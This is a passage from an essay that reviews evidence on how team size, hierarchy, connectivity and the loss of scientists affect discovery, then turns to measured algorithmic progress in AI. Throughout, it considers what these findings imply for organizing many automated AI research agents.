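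There is fairly good evidence that large teams do more of the work of extending known results. The evidence that small teams are more likely to overturn known results is much weaker, and nobody has shown that changing a team's size would change what it discovers.

### Flat teams and distant teams

Two teams of the same size can work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what. They counted people who conceived, led or wrote up the research as leaders, and calculated the share of leaders on each team. They then trained a model to estimate that share for 16.4 million other papers.

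Flat teams, in which a large share of members lead, combined topics in more unusual ways than hierarchical teams and were less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers got fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when the same person worked in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size, so hierarchy may explain some of what other studies attribute to size.

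Xu and colleagues say that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. A routine project may simply need one planner and many assistants. The estimated ratios are also imperfect, correlating at 0.66 with the reported ones. The model infers who led partly from career length and past citations, so it may count some teams as flat because their members are experienced.

Distance seems to separate planning from carrying out in a similar way. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28% for teams in one place to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. When they controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%.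 Most of the original difference therefore came from who worked remotely and what they worked on.

People's roles in these teams changed more. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked on site and 51% when they worked remotely, but they were about equally likely to perform experiments either way. The drop in conceiving research was largest for junior researchers. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation records conceived the research together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In on-site teams, the citation gap made little difference.

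Lin, Frey and Wu think that early ideas are hard to put into words, so people develop them better face to face. AI agents may have a similar problem, because an agent that receives only a written task from another agent does not receive the half-formed reasons behind it.

### One large group of agents or many small ones

All of these studies are about people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. If agents behave like human teams, a company should use a large coordinated group to extend a promising result and many small separate groups to look for new directions. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans similarly advises research funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

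Counting by person instead of by paper strengthens the case for small groups. If a solo paper is as likely as a five-person paper to become highly cited, five people working separately should produce five times as many highly cited papers as they would together. This assumes that one person can finish a paper as fast as five can together, which is often false for humans. It may also be false for agents when a project needs a lot of computing power, because five separate projects would each get only a fifth of what is available.

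Some of the reasons large human teams avoid risk don't apply to AI agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that big teams need a steady stream of successes to pay their bills, and that they have more reputation to lose, but agents have no salaries or careers. A company could still make its agents just as cautious by rewarding them for quick, measurable gains, or by having them all choose projects from one shared list of recent successes.

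How a company organizes a large group of agents may matter as much as the group's size. If one agent plans and 999 carry out its instructions, the leadership ratio is 0.001, which makes the group far more hierarchical than almost any human team. If it behaves like hierarchical human teams, we'd expect it to be good at developing the planner's idea and poor at producing others. Making every agent a leader might not help, because a thousand copies of one planner might all propose the same thing, without the different knowledge that human co-leaders bring.

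Small groups of identical copies also have that problem. They would need different starting points and a way to compare results before too many of them repeat the same experiment. A company could then give the most promising results to a larger group, just as large human teams have often built on the work of small ones.

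## Natural experiments: what happens when scientists or connections are lost

A star scientist's coauthors may publish a lot because the star gives them ideas, or because the star chooses collaborators who would have published a lot anyway. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by studying deaths, expulsions and wars, which remove scientists or cut links between them for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone's research was going. Economists call such events natural experiments.

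Most of these studies compare changes in output instead of levels. Suppose that scientists who lose a collaborator go from 20 papers to 17, while similar scientists who lose nobody go from 20 to 18. The estimated effect of the loss is one paper, because the comparison group also fell by two. This assumes that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the loss, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years.

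Natural experiments are good at measuring how a loss affects the people close to it, but less good at showing whether someone else eventually made the discoveries the lost scientist would have made. The two models of discovery differ on that second question.

### When a star dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They died at 57 on average, and each had about 47 coauthors on American medical school faculties. The researchers paired nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had survived.

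The researchers weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal. On this measure, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% when papers written with the star were left out. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering. The average coauthor had not published with the star for nine years, so interrupted joint projects probably don't explain the decline.

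The coauthors' output seems to have fallen because they lost access to the star's ideas. The estimates imply a drop of about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6% among the rest. Working at the same university made no clear difference, and neither did the star's connections to the panels that award federal grants. Losses seemed to be larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was well funded. Some of these differences are barely statistically significant, and the researchers call their evidence circumstantial.

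If 47 people each lose about 5% of their output, the combined loss is about what two or three of them produce. That is a rough estimate of what a star added to other people's work, on top of the star's own papers. It would be strong evidence for the individual insight model if nobody else made up the loss. The study's main weakness is that it covered only coauthors, so its data can't show whether anybody did.

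### Newcomers in the star's field

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how a star scientist's death affected researchers who had not collaborated with the star. They started from 452 stars who had died and used the wording and subject headings of papers to identify small subfields around each star's recent work. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost their star with 31,142 similar subfields whose star was still alive.

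After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21%, while papers by other scientists rose by about 9%. Collaborators had written only 11% of the earlier papers, so a modest rise among other scientists could outweigh the decline. Within five years of the death, it had fully offset the decline. Total papers rose by about 5% over the whole period, although this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

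Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, and about the same number as before that ranked in the bottom quarter.

The stars had probably not kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a federal grant panel and only three edited a journal. But papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the more highly cited stars died and by about 4% after the others died, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to compete with a dominant figure. The increase also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators had influence over grants or journals. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because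 fields with very eminent stars may also differ in other ways.

The study's title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die. But most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, whereas the remark suggests old scientists defending old theories.

In one study, collaborators lost a source of ideas that they could not replace, while in the other, the subfield gained from people whom the star had discouraged. A field can therefore replace a star even when the star's collaborators cannot. But the newcomers did not publish more in total, so at least some of their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The subfield study also can't measure what the stars had contributed earlier in their careers, and some of the subfields might not have existed without them.

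### Losing an ordinary collaborator

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, and compared the two inventors' collaborators. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators earned about 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower.

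Most of the inventors who died were not stars. Their collaborators did worse after the death even when the two collaborators had had similar earnings, and the effect was larger when the inventor who died had earned more. Other inventors at the same firm did no worse. They were slightly more likely to be employed afterwards and had slightly more patents, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion. Jaravel and colleagues also found no clear effect on people who had worked with the surviving collaborators but not with the inventor who died.

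Averaged over the years after the death, the survivors' patents fell by about 9%. Patents they produced without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%, so at least two-thirds of the loss was work the pair would have done together. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together longer. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that collaborators build up "team-specific capital", meaning skills and experience useful only with that partner.

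The 15% loss is nearly twice what the stars' coauthors lost, but this doesn't mean that ordinary inventors are harder to replace than stars. The surviving inventors had made an average of about 55% of their patents with the person who died, whereas the typical coauthor of a star had written only one paper with the star. The loss was also much larger when the inventor who died was among the top 2% by citations.

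The main weakness is that the records do not give the cause of death, so some partnerships may have wound down during a long illness. Excluding people who had claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses gave similar results. A fall in one person's patents also doesn't show that the inventions were never made, since a rival may have patented them.

When an inventor dies, colleagues lose both the person and the connection, whereas a bankruptcy can break the connection while leaving the person free to work elsewhere. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their firm went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This is evidence that the connection itself is valuable, although the teams that stayed together may already have been the best ones.

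AI agents might avoid much of this loss. A company can save two agents' working history and copy it to other pairs, which nobody can do with two inventors who have spent ten years learning each other's habits.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among the dismissed. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used data from all 33 German universities to track the remaining scientists from 1925 to 1938. He compared those whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had lost nobody.

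Waldinger found no evidence that scientists became less productive when colleagues in their own department left. In the published version of the study, he reports that even very distinguished scientists had no effect on the productivity of the people around them (Waldinger, 2012).

Coauthors mattered much more. In the 2009 version, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Productivity fell only for scientists who had written with the lost colleague in the previous four years. Waldinger also describes Alexander Oettl's study of scientists' deaths, which found that coauthors lost a great deal when the person who died had been especially helpful to them or especially productive.

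Doctoral students depended on their departments more than professors did. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals of mathematics professors to estimate how faculty quality affects doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Times Higher Education reports that the dismissals most harmed the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited. Waldinger attributes the difference between students and professors to professors' networks outside their university, which young researchers did not yet have.

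The main weakness of this evidence is that a dictatorship changes universities in many other ways. Waldinger checked whether changes in funding, changes in incentives or the number of committed Nazis in a department could explain his results, and concluded that they probably could not. The lack of an effect on departmental colleagues is harder to interpret, because dismissals may have given those who stayed more laboratory space or better chances of promotion, which could have hidden a loss. German science could still have lost a lot, because the dismissed scientists were often the best in their fields, and Germany lost their own work as well as their help to others.

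### When researchers arrive

Some of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, while inventors already working in them did not become much more productive.

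These eminent émigrés attracted newcomers, whereas the stars of American medicine had discouraged them. The émigrés may have done so because they brought knowledge that few Americans had. Outsiders to a medical subfield, by contrast, could already read the star's papers.

The main weakness is that American employers may have recruited émigrés into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser, Voena and Waldinger therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing fields with America in mind. They still found a substantial increase.

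The collapse of the Soviet Union produced a very different result. Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades with little Western contact and concentrated on different topics from the Americans. After 1992, many of them emigrated to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Americans who worked on the topics in which the Soviets were strong with those who worked on other topics.

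The Americans who faced the most competition published less and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The Soviet mathematicians' papers filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

It would be too harsh to conclude from this case that the parallel exponent λ is zero, meaning that a field produces no more when it gains researchers. Universities had a limited number of mathematics jobs and journals a limited number of pages, so a count of papers might not have risen much however good the newcomers' ideas were. The comparison between topics would also miss any benefit that spread to all American mathematicians equally, such as access to Soviet methods.

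The same limits help explain why the chemists and the mathematicians had such different effects. The patent office does not cap the number of patents it grants, so an American inventor could enter an émigré's field without displacing anyone. But a mathematician who took a professorship usually left one fewer for others.

### When scientists lose touch

The First World War cut scientists off from research that still existed. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners could no longer easily read each other's journals or meet at conferences. Allied scientists kept boycotting their former enemies for several years after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their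 own country.

Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most in absolute terms.

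These findings support parts of both models. A small share of research seems to matter far more than the rest, as an insight theorist would expect, but its value depends on other people being able to read it. The main weakness of this evidence is that scientists also joined the army, lost students and switched to military research during the war, and these disruptions may have affected the most international fields more than others.

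Informal contact can matter too. When American states banned alcohol, they closed the saloons, where many men met and talked. Michael Andrews's *Bar Talk* compares counties that had allowed alcohol until the state ban with counties that were already dry. Patenting in the newly dry counties fell by 8 to 18% a year relative to the others.

The decline was smaller among women, who rarely went to saloons. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that prohibition damaged the local economy and so everybody invented less. But it doesn't rule it out, because more men than women may have lost their jobs when breweries and saloons closed.

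The decline was largest in the first three years, after which patenting recovered. As people rebuilt their social lives, they met new collaborators and began to patent in new areas. The inventors could evidently replace lost acquaintances within a few years, whereas the stars' coauthors never made up for the loss of the star, whose ideas were harder to replace than someone to talk to.

### Talent that never reaches research

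Researchers can study the effects of a star scientist's death, but there is usually no record of the loss when a gifted person never enters science. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) addresses this problem by following people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000.

Even among these exceptional teenagers, scores predicted later research output. Each extra point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. But contestants from low-income countries produced about 34% fewer publications and received about 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

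The study isn't a natural experiment, because no outside event changed anyone's score or country. Higher scorers may have received better training or more encouragement, so talent may not fully explain the link between scores and output. Contestants who left mathematics may also have done valuable work in engineering or business, which the study would not count.

Even so, the results fit poorly with a strict version of either model. Talent predicts output even among people who are all very capable, which an accumulation theorist might not expect. Yet much of that talent goes unused, so the number of great mathematicians does not depend only on how many gifted people are born. Mathematics has also carried on without those whose talent went unused, and nobody can say which theorems are missing or late as a result.

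### Individuals, connections and crowding

The strongest evidence for irreplaceable individuals is the lasting loss to stars' coauthors. The careers of German doctoral students and, less directly, the Olympiad scores support the same view. But each of these results is about what one person did or what happened to people nearby. The only study that followed whole subfields found that outsiders replaced the missing papers within about five years. The individual insight model therefore explains a collaborator's career better than it explains a field's total output.

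The evidence that connections matter comes from more varied events. Bankruptcy, prohibition and the wartime break in scientific exchange all reduced output among people who had kept their own abilities, and the émigré chemists increased output by bringing knowledge to a place that lacked it. Each case has its own rival explanation, but no single one fits them all. In the German departments, scientists' output fell sharply when a coauthor left but apparently not when other colleagues in their department did, which suggests that proximity alone is not enough.

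Crowding is clearest among the American mathematicians, with traces among the inventors who did slightly better after a colleague died. Adding researchers achieves little when the number of positions is fixed, and a fixed amount of attention has a similar effect in very large fields. Crowding is a separate problem from duplicated work, because a newcomer with entirely original ideas can still fail to find a job or readers.

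A company that runs AI researchers can avoid some of these losses. Its best system can't die suddenly, and every new copy starts with the training that a German doctoral student could get only from a good department. The company would still face crowding if it added agents without adding computing power, because the new agents' experiments might mostly displace the old agents' experiments.

Starting every agent from the approach that currently performs best might also recreate the problem of the dominant star. The newcomers who revived the stars' subfields had spent years working on something else, so a company that wanted that benefit would have to let some agents do the same.

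## Experiments with human groups: size, connection and variety

Deaths and wars cut the links between scientists, but they also change many other things. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to groups at random and decide whose results each person sees. The groups then have similar talent on average, so differences in their results should come from size, connection or chance. For the same reason, these experiments can't show how much one exceptional member would contribute.

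### Keeping a skill and improving it

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier tested Henrich's prediction that larger groups are better at keeping complex skills. *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) reports that 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched videos on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then made one or the other in each of 15 rounds. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round, players saw how the rest of their group had done and could study one person's method step by step.

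Groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowheads and kept the nets at their original quality. In the smaller groups, the arrowheads never improved and the nets became simpler. Much as in Henrich's model, most copies were worse than the original, but a larger group was more likely to include somebody who matched or improved on it.

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and argued that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) answered that a single isolated player would have had about an 80% chance of making arrowheads instead of nets in the final round. If the members of a group behave independently, the chance that nobody is still making nets is 64% in a pair, 17% in a group of eight and 3% in a group of 16. A large group can therefore keep a skill even if its members are no better at it individually. The share of players making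 nets rose with group size, but this could have been chance. Henrich's model relies on the same effect of numbers, so the result still supports it.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and others published a similar experiment with image editing and knot tying at the same time. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how they compared chains in which each newcomer learned from one predecessor with chains in which five newcomers could learn from five predecessors. The five-person chains became better at image editing and lost less of their skill at knots. Most newcomers in these chains copied the most successful person, although they could have combined several people's methods.

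*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) used a task in which partial solutions are easy to combine. Each participant had 12 minutes to work on a 100-piece jigsaw without a picture, but could see earlier participants' unfinished puzzles. The number of pieces completed rose from one generation to the next when participants could see three puzzles, but showed no clear improvement when they could see only one. The experiment had only five chains of each kind. A jigsaw also makes pooling look unusually good, because all correct fragments are compatible with each other, while research ideas often are not.

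Pooling designs did not clearly help in an experiment with paper planes. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to build planes that would fly as far as possible. In chains where each student studied one earlier plane, the planes flew 1.2 metres further by the eighth generation. In chains where each student had to study two or four, the planes did not clearly improve, even though the best of those studied was better to begin with. Students copied less accurately when they had more planes to study, perhaps because they couldn't remember so much.

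In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi object that the students had to spend 90 seconds on every plane, good or bad, whereas Henrich's learners choose whom to copy. They count five experiments that support an effect of group size. Their objection is fair, and it narrows the claim about group size. A larger group helps people who can pick out its best results, but the benefit may disappear if they have to absorb all of them.

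### A game in which too much sharing hurts

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game in which players develop a remedy for a virtual virus. It works like this:

1. Players start with six ingredients and mix three at a time. They may repeat an ingredient, so there are 56 possible mixes, each with its own score.
2. Two of these mixes tie for the highest score. One gives the player a new ingredient, A1, and the other gives B1.
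3. Mixes that contain A1 can lead to A2 and then A3. Mixes that contain B1 can lead to B2 and then B3.
4. To reach the fourth level, players have to combine A3 with B3, so a group that has developed only one branch is stuck.

Derex and Boyd divided 144 students into 24 groups of six and gave each student 72 trials. In the 12 fully connected groups, students saw the mixes of everyone in their group after each trial. In the other 12 groups, students worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's mixes for the first 36 trials. Each student then visited another pair once, for three trials, before returning to their own.

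| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 trials. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group ended up on one branch, and the scoring discouraged anyone from leaving it. The best mixes of starting ingredients score 48, while even the worst mix that contains A1 scores more than 60. A player who had A1 therefore had to accept lower scores while looking for B1, and players' pay depended on their total score.

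Every partly connected group that found both A3 and B3 went on to combine them. Five groups failed to find both. In three of them, all three pairs took the same branch. If pairs choose at random, this should happen a quarter of the time with three pairs, but only about once in 500 times with ten. In the other two, pairs that had started on different branches met too early, and the lower-scoring pair abandoned its branch.

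The result is encouraging for a company whose AI researchers are identical copies. The pairs became different because they made different discoveries early on and built on them, not because they started with different knowledge or training. Copies of an AI system might diverge in the same way if the company kept them apart for long enough and they didn't all begin with the same guess.

Derex and Boyd warn that copying was unusually easy in their game. Where skills are hard to learn, small isolated groups would lose more of them and invent more slowly. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) accordingly found in a model that an intermediate amount of separation works best.

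### Fast networks and slow ones

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had already found a similar pattern in a 2007 simulation. Each agent in their model looks for the best combination of yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on several others, so an agent that changes one choice at a time often reaches a solution that no single change can improve, even though much better solutions exist. Researchers call such a solution a local peak, and they call a problem with many local peaks rugged. An agent copies a better solution if it can see one, and otherwise tries a small change to its own. Agents that could all see each other improved quickly, but agents that could see only a few neighbours found better solutions in the long run.

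The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion with a model of scientists who choose between an established method and a new one. Each scientist tests whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with neighbours. If the first tests of the new method happen to go badly, a fully connected community may abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparsely connected community, some scientists are still testing the new method when better results come in. Zollman's sparse communities were slower but chose the better method more often.

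Zollman's real-life example is the stomach ulcer. A large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect depends on the problem being hard to learn about, for instance because there are few scientists or the two methods are nearly equal. With thousands of AI researchers sharing data, a few unlucky tests would usually matter less.

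Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result to Lazer and Friedman. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot. The map had many peaks, which should have favoured slow networks, but the networks that spread information fastest did best.

Ruggedness alone can't explain the disagreement. *Collective search on rugged landscapes* (Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu, 2016) simulated fast and slow networks on 15 problems and reproduced both results. Mason and Watts's map had about 1,090 peaks and one of the Lazer and Friedman problems had about 1,140, yet a different network did better on each.

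How easily people can escape from a poor peak seems to matter more. On Mason and Watts's map, anyone could jump to any spot, so one lucky guess could rescue the whole group. In the remedy game, nobody can make a fourth-level mix without first making the earlier discoveries. Research with great serial depth is more like the remedy game, since a team that abandons a line of work early never finds out where it would have led. The length of an experiment matters too. In simulations of Mason and Watts's map, the slow network eventually caught up, so stopping early would have made the fast network look better than it was.

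The other main influence is how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that slow networks do better when people copy the most successful person they can see. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, fast networks do better when people adopt the most common solution. Waiting for a solution to become common slows its spread, which gives the group more time to explore.

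*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying a solution from working on it together. In its model, groups whose members only copy often do worse than people working independently. When agents with different skills mainly collaborate, the best-connected networks perform best. A shared leaderboard encourages copying, and AI agents that can see each other's scores sometimes converge on similar approaches, as discussed later. Sharing intermediate results and criticism might do less harm, though agents with similar skills would have less to offer each other.

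The experiment closest to AI research supports slow networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models. The groups with slower networks found better solutions every time. However, participants adopted only solutions that improved their score, and this kind of copying also favours slow networks in the simulations. Fast communication might do less harm to a team willing to accept worse scores for a while.

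### Thinking together and thinking apart

Talking can reduce a group's output even when nobody copies anyone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four Yale students who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone. After the researchers removed duplicates, the sets who worked alone had nearly twice as many ideas. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of the loss to taking turns. People who had to wait while others spoke produced far fewer ideas, even if they couldn't hear what the others were saying.

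AI agents can all write at once, so they should avoid most of this loss. The finding also covers only the first stage of a project, when people list ideas without developing or testing them. On longer tasks, the benefits of working together can outweigh the losses. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Watts, Mao and Suri had 47 online teams of up to 32 people map the effects of a disaster. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but the largest teams still did better than the same number of independent workers.

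### How closely the games resemble research

Derex and Boyd's game takes about 36 minutes, and most of these experiments used groups of 16 or fewer. Nobody knows whether the advantage of separate groups grows, shrinks or disappears when there are thousands of them and the work lasts for years.

The experimenters also know the answers in advance and decide how the problem rewards sharing. Derex and Boyd made progress depend on combining two branches, and Kempe and Mesoudi chose a puzzle in which every correct piece helps. Their experiments show that each effect can happen, but we would need to know which kind of problem is more common in science to predict how often each effect happens there.

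Players in these experiments nearly always see an accurate score within seconds. Research results are often noisy, so people may need to hear about a new method from several sources before they trust it. Derex and Mesoudi point out that this need would favour denser networks, as would skills that are hard to learn.

### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Archaeological evidence covers thousands of years and skills that people needed to survive, but no researcher assigned people to the groups. Henrich's main case was Tasmania. He thought people there had lost bone tools, warm clothing and other things after Tasmania became an island more than 10,000 years ago.

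Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use of the evidence. They argue that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person available. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everybody copies only a parent or the most common behaviour. They also think that a shrinking group could make up for lost experts by practising more, and that it might keep using its nets even if they caught 90 fish a day instead of 100.

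Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person a share p of the time and a parent otherwise, then

change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Unless p is zero, it affects how fast skill changes but not the critical population. If only a tenth of learning were from the best person, skill in the earlier example of a group of 4,000 would rise by 0.037 per generation instead of 0.37. This answers the objection about parents well, since people who see a much better hunter or net maker presumably learn from them at least occasionally.

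The reply by Henrich and colleagues offers less support for the Tasmanian case, which they set aside for a separate paper. Fay and colleagues cite an archaeological review concluding that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but were later making more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, Tasmania is a poor example of the model, even if the mathematics is sound.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 study compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five or six times as many kinds of tools, so the returns to population diminished steeply. The relationship was also loose, since Yap had 43 kinds with about 4,800 people and the Trobriand Islands had 19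 with about 8,000. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because better fishing tools can feed more people.

Studies elsewhere disagree. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding societies, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, although Collard is a critic of Henrich's model. But Kempe and Mesoudi report that his earlier studies of hunter-gatherers found no such relationship.

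Henrich and colleagues object that the hunter-gatherer studies used census figures, whereas the model is about the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failed prediction on contact that nobody measured. The distinction also applies to a company's count of its AI researchers, because in Henrich's model a million agents split into groups of ten, with no exchange of results between groups, have an effective population of ten.

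## The history of AI research: a few large ideas or many small ones?

Automated AI researchers would work on AI itself, and the history of that field is a better test of the two models than most because its advances are easier to measure. Anyone with enough chips can train an old kind of AI system and a new one, and compare how much computing power each needs to perform equally well. There is no similar way to work out how many ordinary insights the theory of natural selection was worth.

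### How researchers measure a better method

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance with less computing power. If an old method needs 100 units of computing power to reach a given score and a new one needs 20, the efficiency gain is 5×. Successive gains multiply, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a 10× gain counts half as much as a 100× gain.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the algorithmic efficiency of training image classifiers rose 44× between 2012 and 2019. They also cited an earlier survey of chess programs, physics simulations and similar software, in which improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. We would expect this pattern if progress came from a steady supply of small ideas.

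*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for language models. The paper fitted a formula to test results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, treating each year's better methods as equivalent to extra model size and training data. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which amounts to a reduction of about 22,000× over nine years. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for 7.2×, or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

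Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that published estimates of the rate of progress range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, and he accepts that this error alone could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

### Tracing the gains to particular ideas

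In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements. Most of the changes raised efficiency by less than 2×, and their effects overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, a modern transformer would have been 21.7× as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The measured gain was 7.9×.

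They then trained both kinds of network on a range of computing budgets and fitted the results to

avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing used and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Because the transformer's error falls faster, its advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth about 77× at 2017 budgets and 352× at 2023 budgets, although the idea had not changed.

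The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model. A developer with ten times the computing power would make the model 5.4 times larger but the training data only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this example.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total (logarithmic) |
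|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This reverses the earlier result, in which the transformer supplied only a fifth of the gain. Ho and colleagues had assumed that the transformer helped by almost the same factor at every scale, so they attributed its growing advantage to other discoveries. If a laboratory kept one modern transformer design and only bought more chips, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with another transformer.

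I would trust the ranking in the table more than the totals.

The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolate the LSTM's scaling trend to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than any it was tested on. Changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% moves the estimated total gain to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in each case.

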